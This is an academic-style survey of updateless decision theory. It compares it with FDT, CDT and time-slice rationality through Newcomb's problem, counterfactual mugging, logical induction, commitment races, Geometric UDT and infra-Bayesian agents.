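Demski replied that UDT has a definite standard, which is expected utility under the agent's own prior. MacAskill objected that this standard gives silly advice, because if your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches, it would tell you to choose avocado even after you had tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Demski answered that UDT evaluates ways of responding to what you learn, so it recommends choosing whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer.

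The exchange shows that UDT doesn't rest on a confusion, but it gives Carol no reason to adopt UDT's standard. She can agree that paying is part of the best policy under her prior and still ask why that should matter to her now.

MacAskill's remaining objections concern how FDT connects a choice to a prediction. If the predictor relies only on the fact that Scots tend to one-box and the English don't, it isn't running anything like your decision function, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. He also imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what the minus sign means there, so he doubts there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. These are serious problems for FDT but not for updateless EDT, which needs no account of logical dependence.

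### Newcomb's Revenge and fair problems

FDT's defenders claim that agents who follow it do better in general than those who follow CDT or EDT. To test this claim, Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge. You may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one that holds $1,000. A demon has worked out what you would do in Newcomb's original problem and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if you would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, since the demon ignores what people do in it. If she is always right, people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,000, and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000.

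Suppose a perfect predictor sets both problems, and you will face Newcomb's problem with probability n and the Revenge with probability 1 − n.

Value of being a one-boxer = n × 1,000,000 + (1 − n) × 1,000

Value of being a two-boxer = n × 1,000 + (1 − n) × 1,001,000

Being a one-boxer is better only if n is above about 0.50025. At even odds, two-boxers are $500 ahead. Schwarz thinks the two problems are about equally far-fetched, so he sees no general advantage in being a one-boxer.

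Defenders of FDT usually answer that such problems are unfair. One LessWrong commenter points out that for any decision theory we can imagine a world where Omega murders its followers, and that we learn nothing about the theory from this. That is a good reason to set aside demons who punish people for following FDT, but it is less clear that it applies to the Revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. Greene's weaker condition requires only that the rewards make no essential reference to the theory the agent follows.

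| | Hitchhiker | Counterfactual mugging | Newcomb's Revenge | Demon who kills followers of FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff depends only on behaviour in the problem at hand | Fair | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Payoff makes no essential reference to the agent's theory | Fair | Fair | Fair | Unfair |

The stricter condition excludes the Revenge because the demon responds to what people do in a different problem. But if a coin toss decides which of the two problems you face, they become parts of one larger problem, and the outcome depends only on your behaviour in it. Counterfactual mugging counts as fair for the same reason, although it is unfair by the narrower of Arbital's two standards.

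Schwarz adds that even the stricter condition doesn't single out FDT. Causal theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the agent doesn't control what is in the box. Evidential theorists can say that an outcome depends on whatever the act is evidence about. By that standard, EDT often does better than FDT, for example in the smoking lesion problem, where people who abstain are healthier on average.

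An updateless agent doesn't have to be a one-boxer. If her prior makes the Revenge at least as likely as Newcomb's problem, her best policy is to take both boxes in each. Schwarz's case therefore refutes the claim that one-boxers do better whatever the world is like, but not the claim that an updateless agent does best in expectation, given her own prior.

One of Schwarz's readers answered that the Revenge is rare, whereas people often decide whether to trust others by judging their character. Schwarz replied that real people value integrity and other people's welfare, so a problem that looks Newcomb-like when we count only money may not be one for them. If he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others. A hitchhiker who would find the guilt of not paying worse than losing $1,000 will pay under CDT, and the driver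 can see this in his face. This solution doesn't extend to Carol, who has promised nothing and owes Omega nothing.

### The authority of earlier selves

A requirement of rationality is synchronic if it concerns how things ought to be at a single time, and diachronic if it concerns how they ought to be across time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* uses these terms to define time-slice rationality, the view that all the fundamental requirements are synchronic. Its main defender is Brian Hedden, who in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) replaces conditionalization, which relates your present beliefs to your earlier ones, with a norm about what to believe given your present evidence. In his 2012 thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, he had already rebutted arguments that rely on sure losses over time by appealing to the idea that rationality evaluates decisions.

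DiGiovanni applies this view to updateless rules. Your earlier and later selves mostly share values but have different evidence, so he treats them as separate decision-makers. If your earlier self can actually bind your later self, she should do so when that is beneficial. But merely intending that your later self will leave the $1,000 beside a full glass box doesn't bind her, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. The two selves may together end up with less than they could have had, because neither controls the whole sequence of choices.

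This gives DiGiovanni an answer to a question Carlsmith asks about the hitchhiker. In the desert, Carlsmith would be willing to rig a bomb that blows off his arm if he doesn't pay in the city, so he asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why your mother, who wants you to survive as much as you do, doesn't burn $5 when a frail and harmless driver demands it after you are both safely in the city. She has no reason to, and on the time-slice view your later self has no more reason than she does. Beth and Carol should both refuse Omega for similar reasons, and none of this depends on the problem being fair.

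Time-slice rationality has trouble with ordinary projects. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons Without Persons* gives the example of earning a degree, which seems to need a stable commitment over several years. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that Hedden's objections do not rule out some diachronic norms, because those norms govern processes. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided they derive from synchronic ones. Even if Podgorski is right, his argument could apply only to Beth, who began a process by resolving to pay, and not to Carol, who never began one.

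But an updateless rule can be stated without appeal to an earlier self, as a synchronic requirement to choose now the response that scores best under a certain prior. Hedden's view is therefore a stronger objection to McClennen, for whom past resolutions matter, than to UDT. DiGiovanni replies separately to someone who says she is choosing a policy, not an act. He says that the policy is best only from the perspective of someone uncertain about the boxes, which she no longer is. Insisting on that perspective assumes that updatelessness is right. However, the same criticism applies to his own side, since time-slice rationality doesn't settle which probabilities she should use to score her options.

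He also observes that people apply updateless reasoning even when they had no earlier self who could have wanted to bind them. In a case from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Followers of FDT in his position are therefore miserable, unlike followers of CDT. This man would have had to make his plan before he was born, whereas Carol could have made hers the day before.

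### Judging a rule by how its followers fare

Greene defends what he calls success-first decision theories, which judge a theory by how well its followers do. He compares the decision theorist to a researcher testing a drug, except that the experiments are imaginary. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on which variable the experimenter changes. If she changes people's acts and holds constant everything their acts don't cause, taking both boxes always adds $1,000. If she changes which decision theory they follow, starting from when they could adopt it, the predictions change too, and followers of a one-boxing theory do far better. In the smoking lesion problem, neither change affects who has the lesion, so smoking comes out ahead either way.

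Greene sets three conditions for a suitable experiment:

- *Accurate beliefs.* The agents' probabilities match the real chances. If they are confident in the predictor, it really is reliable.
- *Unlimited processing.* They have the time and ability to work out what their theory recommends.
- *No rewards for the theory itself.* What happens to them may depend on their choices, and on predictions of those choices, but not on the theory they follow as such.

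Greene compares a demon who kills causal theorists to someone who poisons every patient given a flu treatment. The poisonings wouldn't show that the treatment was ineffective. His argument therefore relies on a fairness condition, although a weak one that admits the Revenge. He suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

Greene tests theories instead of acts because he thinks it would be odd if being rational made someone do worse than others with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. Schwarz prefers to compare how the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how people came to face them. By Schwarz's measure, a hitchhiker who refuses to pay once he is in the city is $1,000 ahead, while by Greene's he does worse because hitchhikers who would refuse usually die in the desert. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his measure is better.

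Counterfactual mugging raises a difficulty that the hitchhiker case doesn't, because Greene's three conditions don't settle how the experimenter should control for the coin. In his experiment, the driver's decision varies with the hitchhiker's theory, but Omega's coin doesn't depend on anyone's theory. If the experimenter holds the coin at tails, payers lose $100 and refusers lose nothing. If she tosses it afresh for each person, payers gain $4,950 on average. Greene's talk of equalising luck favours fresh tosses, but Carol can reply that she knows how the coin landed, so the result is part of her evidence.

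Greene also finds a gap in Meacham's theory. If an agent scores plans by what they are evidence for, the theory recommends abstaining in the smoking lesion problem, as updateless EDT can. If she scores them by what they cause, the recommendation depends on whether she would be choosing before or after the prediction. Suppose the predictor acts at noon on 1 July 2017. With no evidence about the date, she has to assign a probability to its being earlier than that, and if that probability is below about 0.001, she should take both boxes. It is hard to see what could make any probability correct, because a plan that nobody made, unlike an actual one, has no date.

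### Putting a whole procedure into a problem

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski proposed that anyone stating a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it. He called this the problem's construction. Bomb includes a predictor who might have left the box empty, so Demski thinks we should judge policies by how they do in every case that could have arisen, not only the one with a bomb.

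Demski has since developed the idea into a definition. A decision problem takes a whole decision procedure as its input and returns a utility and a record of what happened. These can depend on what the procedure would do in several situations, but not on its source code. The definition therefore rules out demons who punish agents for following a particular theory, so this argument also assumes a kind of fairness. It still allows the demon in the Revenge, who only has to ask what someone would do in Newcomb's problem.

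He then calls a problem calibrated for an agent's procedure if the beliefs it gives her match what happens when she is put into it. The smoking lesion problem isn't calibrated for CDT. Causal agents always smoke, so a statistic about how smokers differ from abstainers can't be true among them. Demski thinks it is unfair to describe a situation wrongly to an agent and then blame her for choosing badly in it.

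The test has a lenient version and a stricter one. The lenient version, observation calibration, lets a predictor ask what someone would do on seeing a full box even if the real box is empty. If we also judge a procedure by its average result, the hitchhiker and Carol should both pay. The stricter version requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate whenever she is consulted, including her beliefs about whether the consultation is only hypothetical. Omega could then ask what Carol would do after tails only if she knew that the question might be hypothetical. Knowing this could give her a reason to pay even if she updated, just as thinking she might be a simulation did. Demski leans towards the lenient version because it seems to cover more problems, but he says he could come to think the two are equally general.

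The argument shows that a description like "you see a bomb" leaves out something we need to compare procedures. It doesn't show that average results are the right basis for advising Carol, who has no use for a procedure that does well on average if it does badly for her. Demski has an independent argument against separating advice about acts from advice about policies. He holds that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, as a shark's skin and fins both serve its swimming, so good advice shouldn't set one of the agent's decisions against another.

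One way to make this precise is to reject a policy if another is at least as good in every possibility the agent cares about separately, and better in at least one. If the driver predicts perfectly, a hitchhiker who pays loses $1,000 and one who refuses loses his life, so he should pay. By the same test, the agent should pay if Omega asks for $100 after either result. But in the original mugging, paying is better on heads and worse on tails, so the test rules out neither policy. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse Omega if she cares about how things go in the real world and treats the coin as settling which world that is. His argument therefore supports the hitchhiker's payment much more firmly than Carol's.

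### Two questions or one

Perhaps causal and updateless theorists don't really disagree. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything we can evaluate, including acts, characters and rules, and calls the result Global CDT. For the hitchhiker, this gives the same two verdicts as Parfit's view. Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on a post by Schmied, similarly holds that CDT identifies the rational act and FDT the rational decision procedure. He thinks Newcomb problems show that the rational procedure doesn't always produce the rational act. He compares this to the ethical dispute over whether to judge each act by its results or to follow the rules that have the best results.

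This position is consistent, but it gives the hitchhiker in the city two verdicts when he has only one decision to make. Under Global CDT, he should not hand over the money. The verdict about character helps him only if he learns it early enough to change his character.

Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), invites readers to change themselves by making a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory would still identify rational choices, while a separate study, commitment theory, would work out what the commitment covers. Schmied says the practical advice is the same as FDT's, but nobody has to call it rational to burn to death. Once in the city, the hitchhiker wishes he could keep his $1,000 but can't bring himself to, which is why the driver picked him up.

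The proposal would make someone in Carol's position more like Beth. If Carol had made the great commitment last year, it would cover Omega even though she had never heard of him. Schmied argues that Global CDT fails here if the coin is deterministic, because heads was never really possible. That is true if she evaluates her character after learning the result, but if she had evaluated it beforehand, she would have given heads a probability of one half, and Global CDT would also have favoured being a payer.

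Schmied calls the commitment tautologically good, but that claim needs qualification. A causal agent who commits herself today gains only with predictors who examine her afterwards, just as she would if she edited her own code. Schmied answers that nobody has yet modelled human beings closely enough for their earlier selves to matter, which is plausible. The agent must also expect few demons who punish people for making the commitment, so this argument relies on fairness too. DiGiovanni would doubt that she has committed herself to anything. Schmied replies that people do get up early because they told themselves to the night before, and that the strength of such resolve is an empirical question. It could easily be strong enough to make someone hand over $100, but few people would trust it to hold if keeping the commitment meant facing a bomb.

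Wei Dai objected that Schmied shouldn't concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational before ruling out a more elegant account, on which we should simply do what is rational at every moment. Schmied, who thinks the updateless theorists are closer to the truth, answered that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments. But if Carol has never made the great commitment, making one now can't affect what Omega predicted. Schmied's proposal therefore gives her no reason to pay, and Dai would need the more elegant account he hopes for to give her one.

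## Which prior to honour: learning, mathematics and other agents

Under an updateless rule, Carol should pay Omega because her prior probability for heads was one half, so the recommendation is only as good as her prior. An agent who updates can often recover from foolish early beliefs once she has enough evidence. An updateless agent also responds to evidence, but she always weighs the branches by her prior, so a foolish belief about a branch that her choices affect never loses its influence.

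Abram Demski illustrates the danger with Lizard World. Suppose your prior gives you an even chance of being there or on Earth, and the lizards give a large reward to anyone who would refuse Omega on Earth. You find yourself on Earth, and Omega asks for $100. Being a payer was worth $4,950 on Earth, so if the lizards' reward is larger than that, the best policy under your prior is to refuse. No-mega had the same effect, but here you can see that you are not in the branch that is costing you money.

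Wei Dai objected that agents who update have a similar weakness. Such an agent might avoid apples all her life because she has a prior belief that a god who never intervenes will reward her for it after death. Demski agreed, but thought updateless agents have a worse problem. An agent who updates can dismiss the lizards once she sees that she is on Earth, so only hypotheses that still fit her evidence can mislead her. Another reader pointed out that a broad prior would also include lizards who reward agents who pay. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger, though he doubted that all such worlds would cancel out.

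### Paying for the same toss every week

Demski also asks what you should do if Omega keeps coming back. The coin has landed tails, and you pay your $100. Every week after that, forever, Omega returns, tells you it is still using the same toss, and asks for another $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that you would have paid.

Your prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so each payment has the same ex ante value, $4,950. (Demski assumes that you can afford the payments, that every dollar is worth the same to you, and that you discount later weeks enough to keep the total finite.) Under a strict updateless rule, you pay every week for ever. After ten years you have paid $52,000, although you have known since the first week that you would get nothing back. With a new toss each week, you would have had a 15 in 16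 chance of at least one reward within four weeks.

Demski expects that many people who would pay at first will feel foolish by the hundredth week. Some of his readers did not, and compared the case to a single mugging that Omega lets you pay off in instalments. They seem to be right, because nothing you learn between visits bears on the toss. If the first payment was rational, the hundredth probably is too. Demski later said that the story mainly convinces people who already share his intuition.

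An agent could stop by letting her prior catch up slowly with her evidence. Suppose she scores her responses with the beliefs she held a year earlier. She then pays for about 52 weeks, until those beliefs include the result of the toss. Omega foresees this, so without discounting her policy is worth

0.5 × 52 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 52 × 100 = $257,400

before the toss. She gets part of the benefit of being updateless, and her loss on tails can't exceed $5,200. But before the toss she would still prefer to bind herself to paying for ever, so she is not dynamically consistent. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires such a rule. He uses it to show that being updateless can conflict with learning.

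### A digit in place of the coin

Now suppose Omega uses a distant binary digit of π that you haven't calculated. It tells you that the digit is 0 and asks for $100. If the digit had been 1, it would have paid you $10,000, provided you are someone who pays when the digit is 0. Your prior treats the two digits as equally likely, so under an updateless rule you still pay, however often Omega returns.

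The excluded branch is stranger here than in Nesov's coin toss. His coin was deterministic, so heads was impossible given the state of the world just before the toss, but a slightly different state would have produced heads, whereas no starting state would have given π a different digit. One of Demski's readers suggested paying only until the day you would have worked out the digit yourself if Omega had never appeared. Another would pay when the offer depended on any single coin toss but was inclined never to pay when it depended on a digit, because one of the two possibilities must contradict something else that is true.

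*Doubts about Updatelessness* examines what Omega would have to predict if the agent can calculate the digit herself. In its version, she gains $2 if the digit is 1 and she would pay on 0, and loses $1 if the digit is 0 and she pays. Suppose she calculates the digit before she chooses a policy. If she gets 1, she adopts the policy of paying on 0, which earns her $2 and costs her nothing because Omega won't ask her to pay. If she gets 0, she adopts the policy of refusing and loses nothing. She averages $1 per digit, whereas someone who always pays averages 50 cents.

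She can do this only if Omega looks at the policy she actually adopted. Omega may instead try to work out what she would do if the digit were 0, which requires imagining that her calculation came out wrong. But there are endless ways to calculate a digit of π, including encrypted and error-checking ones. To falsify them all consistently, Omega would have to falsify more and more of mathematics.

If Omega alters only the obvious calculations, its predictions depend on the agent's methods. Suppose the digit is really 1 and two agents calculate it correctly. One uses a roundabout method that Omega's alterations miss, so in Omega's imagined world she still gets 1, adopts the policy of paying, and earns $2. The other uses a standard method, which Omega alters, so in the imagined world she gets 0 and refuses, and in reality she earns nothing. The problem is unfair because the payoff depends on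 how an agent reaches her decision.

This gives an agent who can calculate the digit a good reason not to pay, but it doesn't help someone who can't. Omega only has to predict how she would respond if told that the digit is 0, and a liar could find that out by telling her it is.

The same essay recommends updating on whatever the predictor holds fixed. Suppose a hint matches the digit 75% of the time, and Omega keeps the hint the same when it imagines the other digit. Someone who ignores the hint and always pays averages 50 cents, while someone willing to pay only when the hint is 1 averages 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 62.5 cents. The practice tosses worked the same way. On this view, you should stop paying for a digit once you can determine it from facts that Omega holds fixed in its imagined world.

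### Early beliefs about mathematics

Ordinary probability theory gives the digit a probability of 0 or 1, because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from her beliefs. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, drops this assumption. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where computer programs trade on mathematical statements. The prices must prevent any reasonably fast program from making unlimited profits on a limited stake.

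Demski and colleagues explain why this standard replaces the usual one, which requires that nobody be able to construct a set of bets that the agent is sure to lose. The usual test is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. A bookmaker who has done a calculation that the bettor hasn't can always find such bets, so logical induction requires only that they be hard to find.

A logical inductor's probabilities improve as it runs, but its early ones can be almost anything. This is awkward for an updateless rule, because it uses early probabilities to score responses. With Nesov's payoffs, a policy of paying is worthwhile if the prior gives the rewarding digit a probability above 1/101. A new inductor might give it 0.3 or 0.003, so arbitrary details of the inductor's starting state could determine whether an agent keeps paying Omega forever.

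*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise. The agent runs an inductor briefly and uses it to choose a policy for using the results of a longer run. In the mugging, she might choose "pay if the longer run shows that the digit is 0" while she is still uncertain about the digit. This handles several of the problems that seem to need an updateless rule. But if the first run is too short, she chooses her policy using arbitrary beliefs, and if it is too long, she already knows the digit. The essay expresses doubt that the method offers the insight a real solution would.

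It is also unclear what counts as an observation. An agent who is only thinking changes her beliefs without observing anything in the usual sense, so Demski and colleagues treat the complete list of her current probabilities as the observation. But at any time, an inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence reporting all of those probabilities would be far longer than any sentence on the list. The agent therefore has no probabilities for the "observations" she is supposed to plan for.

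Researchers had hoped from the beginning to build an updateless rule on logical induction. *Universal Inductors* set out the plan soon after the 2016 paper. An early design, described in *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, confused uncertainty about which axioms are true with uncertainty about what a particular calculation will give. It made the agent updateless about the axioms, but a mugging over a digit of π depends on the result of a calculation.

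*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why an agent who just uses an inductor's latest probabilities does badly. She can take $5 or $10, and she knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, but a much more powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, she also gets a large reward, say $100, provided that the predictor expects her to take the $5 when the bit is 0. The policy of taking $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 averages $57.50. But when the bit is 0, she already knows she can't get the reward, so she takes the $10. The predictor expects this, so she averages $10.

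The other obstacle is the familiar problem of saying what would follow from an act the agent doesn't choose. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a substitute for updatelessness that would work if somebody solved that problem.

Demski and Martín Soto built a version of UDT on logical induction in 2023, but Demski and colleagues admit that it isn't very good. Their 2025 paper describes an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with the problem of size by adding constraints on sentences too long for the inductor to assign probabilities to. Changes in the inductor's probabilities can then be treated as ordinary updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this and a few further constraints, such as requiring expected values to add up properly, would allow UDT 1.0 to work for agents with limited computation. Dai's *UDT shows that decision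 theory is more puzzling than ever* still lists updatelessness about logic as an open problem.

### Revising the prior

A prior can also be poor because the agent had not thought of something important. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK, considers what an updateless agent should do once she thinks of it. The example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

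Alice plays against a predictor who works out exactly how she would respond to each of his moves, then moves first. A normal predictor makes whichever move is best for him given those responses. A crazy one drives straight on whatever Alice would do. Alice gets 1 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
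| Dare even if he dares | He swerves: 1 | He dares: −10 |
| Swerve if he dares | He dares: −1 | He dares: −1 |

If c is her prior probability that he is crazy, her expected payoff is 1 − 11c if she dares and −1 if she swerves. Swerving is the better policy when c is above 2/11, or about 18%.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She settles on daring, sees him dare, and only then realises that he may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have started with if she had thought of crazy predictors, and follows the best policy under that prior. With a revised c of 50%, daring scores −4.5, so she swerves. With a revised c of 10%, daring scores −0.1, so she dares and crashes.

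Revising a prior in this way differs from updating. An agent who updated on seeing him dare would swerve no matter how rare crazy predictors were, because the only outcomes left would be −1 and −10. Alice still scores whole policies from the starting point, but with a better list of possibilities. One reader noted the similarity to Meacham's cohesive decision theory.

The proposal doesn't specify what the revised prior should be. Some philosophers hold that thinking of a new possibility shouldn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Others reply that the discovery may be evidence about the old possibilities.

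Demski extends the idea to an agent who discovers better principles for choosing a prior. A person can expect her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones without knowing what they will be, as she does whenever she plans to look something up. This counts against an objection that a strict updateless theorist may raise, that an agent has to trust her own prior because it is her most accurate description of the world. Demski imagines that designers of an AI system have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would want the system to find out which candidate was right and drop the other, rather than keep averaging the two.

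Other players can exploit an open-minded agent. With a revised c of 50%, even a normal predictor will dare, because he foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 1 from him. Macé and colleagues consider letting her ignore new possibilities whenever considering them would make her exploitable. But under the prior she now accepts, her expected payoff from daring is still only −4.5, so they think she should sometimes accept being exploited.

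The writer who first described commitment races objected that this doesn't solve the problem, because agents could behave crazily on purpose to make others revise their priors and give way. Macé and colleagues answered that an open-minded agent gives others a reason to tell her only about things she would have wanted to consider from the start. This answer is persuasive if the number of crazy drivers doesn't depend on how she treats them. If drivers become crazy because people like Alice give way, her policy affects c, and a revised prior that leaves this out is still poor.

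### Racing to commit

In a commitment race, each agent tries to fix her policy before the other does. Suppose two drivers play Chicken with Alice's payoffs and neither is a perfect predictor. A driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid a crash, but the other may exploit this and leave her with −1. If she commits to daring, she gets 1 if the other gives way and −10 if not. Committing is better than a sure −1 when she is more than 9/11 (about 82%) confident that the other will give way. If both drivers are 90% confident, they both commit and crash.

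The race can begin before anybody acts. Thinking about the other driver may convince her that he is going to dare, and if she would then give way, he gains from her thinking about him. So she has a reason to commit while she still knows little. Soto argues that every updateless agent faces a trade-off, because the more her acts depend on what she learns, the better she can fit them to her circumstances, but the more easily others can steer her. She can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would also depend on what she had learned.

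Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent neither refuses to learn nor fears information. For her, learning means responding to news as her earlier self would have wanted, so she needs to stay ignorant only if somebody would harm himself to punish her for knowing something. Soto agreed about learning but said that the agent still has to decide in advance which of her acts may depend on which facts, and that no rule can settle this for every prior. Yudkowsky's reply shows that information won't hurt an updateless agent by the standard of her own prior. But agents with different priors can each meet that standard and still choose policies that clash, as when two drivers crash into each other.

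According to Soto, Yudkowsky also expects superintelligent AI systems to be clever enough to coordinate. Soto doubts this because he thinks avoiding commitment races may be like trying to beat a copy of oneself at Go. As a system improves, it can beat a human more easily, but not its copy, which improves too.

One of Soto's readers proposed daring back at a bully just often enough to make him regret not cooperating. Suppose each driver gets 0 if both swerve. If the bully always dares and the other driver dares with probability r, he averages 1 − 11r, which is less than 0 once r is above 1/11. At that threshold she averages about −1.8, compared with −1 if she always swerves. Soto objects that this works only if the two drivers agree on what a fair outcome would be. Otherwise each may see the other as the bully and keep retaliating.

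Another reader suggested updating on every calculation but not on any observation. Such an agent pays Omega when the bet depends on a coin toss but not when it depends on a digit, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto mainly worries that other agents may not do the same, because they could still gain by committing before they finish thinking.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT*, a later proposal by Demski, treats the choice of prior as a negotiation. Suppose people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and a powerful AI system can find out which within seconds. Making puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and making rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. In the simple version, the value under each hypothesis about human values depends only on what the system makes in the world where that hypothesis is true. In the "nosy" version,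 it also depends on what the system would have made in the other world, as it might for someone who cared about puppies everywhere.

| Policy | Expected value, simple version | Expected value, nosy version |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the simple version, an updateless system finds out what people value and makes it. In the nosy version, it always makes rainbows, even when it knows that people value puppies. Demski doesn't want to rule out nosy hypotheses, because human values may well be nosy.

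His solution uses the mathematician John Nash's rule for dividing gains. Each hypothesis has a fallback, which is the value it would get if the system updated and then chose the best act. The system chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over their fallbacks. In the nosy version, a system that updated would make whatever people value, so the fallback is 90 for the puppy hypothesis and 100 for the rainbow hypothesis. Always making rainbows would give the puppy hypothesis zero, and no other policy makes both better off, so the system still makes whatever people value. If each thing were twice as easy to make in the other world, the system would make rainbows where people value puppies and puppies where people value rainbows, which would be worth 180 to the puppy hypothesis and 200 to the rainbow hypothesis.

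One reader objected that if both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, it makes no difference which world this is, and the system should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds fully describe what people want. But if the odds reflect uncertainty about definite values that people can't yet state, he thinks people should prefer a system that protects those values whatever they turn out to be.

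The method's answer for Omega's coin depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying yields $100 less than refusing under tails, so there is no bargain and the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both results, paying raises the expected value under that hypothesis by $4,950, and the agent pays. The agent must therefore decide which chance results count as separate hypotheses before applying the method.

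The fallback, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree, also matters. In an earlier sketch, Demski imagines that you have $500, that Omega will come five times about the same toss, and that the versions of you that see heads and tails both end up with nothing if they fail to agree.

| Times you would pay | Money on tails | Money on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
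| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

You would pay twice and then stop. But if failing to agree left each side with its $500, you would never pay. An ordinary updateless agent would also stop after two payments if she valued money by its logarithm, because the policy with the highest average logarithm also has the highest product. People usually care less about each extra dollar as they get richer, so the example doesn't show that stopping requires a bargain.

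Demski acknowledges another fault. If the prior includes two hypotheses with exactly opposite values, any gain for one is a loss for the other. A policy that harms neither of them therefore leaves both exactly where they were, and the product is zero. The rule then can't tell the fallback from a policy that would benefit every other hypothesis. (Two losses multiply to a positive number, as a reader noticed, so the rule also has to exclude policies that make any hypothesis worse off.)

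### An agent that plans for the worst case

Geometric UDT starts from a prior and then adjusts it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a researcher known as Diffractor introduced in 2020, allows an agent to have no probabilities at all for some possibilities. She keeps a set of candidate descriptions of the world and scores each policy by its worst result under any of them, like the cautious bettor at Ellsberg's urn. Each candidate consists of a probability distribution, a weight λ and a fixed amount b, and it gives a policy the score

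λ × (expected utility under the distribution) + b

When an observation excludes a branch, the agent doesn't discard what that branch was worth. She adds it to b.

With this rule, the bettor at the urn would keep to her plan. Suppose the urn holds g green balls, and a green ball would have paid her $100. After she hears "not green", b is 100 × g/90. Betting on amber scores 100 × 30/90 plus b, which could be as low as $33. Betting on blue scores 100 × (60 − g)/90 plus b, which is $67 whatever g is, so she bets on blue, as planned. If a green ball would have paid nothing, b is zero and she bets on amber, again as planned. She stays consistent but gives up consequentialism, because her bet depends on what a green ball would have paid.

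In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented the theory in what they describe as the first working program of its kind. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns to make better choices by trying actions and receiving rewards. Their program handles only simple problems with finitely many outcomes, in which its acts don't change the situation it faces next. To keep the calculations manageable, it stores only the candidates that could turn out to be the worst.

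They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The program chooses a probability p of taking only the opaque box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is therefore

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

The expected payoff rises with p, the probability of one-boxing, when 10 × (2α − 1) is greater than 1, or equivalently when the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 55%. This threshold is higher than the usual 50.05% because the large prize is only ten times the small one. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing averages $9 and two-boxing $2. In the simulations, the program one-boxed above the threshold and two-boxed below it.

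This shows that the program correctly finds the best policy, but little else. Aryal and colleagues gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they acknowledge that it had nothing to learn. Any program that compared policies with the formula above would have done the same, even if it didn't consider worst cases or update in a special way. They also acknowledge that an evidential agent would one-box too. The test doesn't show that an agent could discover from experience that something was predicting it. The program also observes nothing before it chooses, so the test can't show whether an agent should honour a prior after learning more.

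Another of their experiments bears more directly on poor priors. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often. In a risky world, the machine that pays out more often also occasionally costs the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse case without assigning a probability to the world being risky, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent has a prior over whether it is.

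| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median shortfall from the best possible policy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with an accurate prior | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who thinks 1% are risky | 609.6 |
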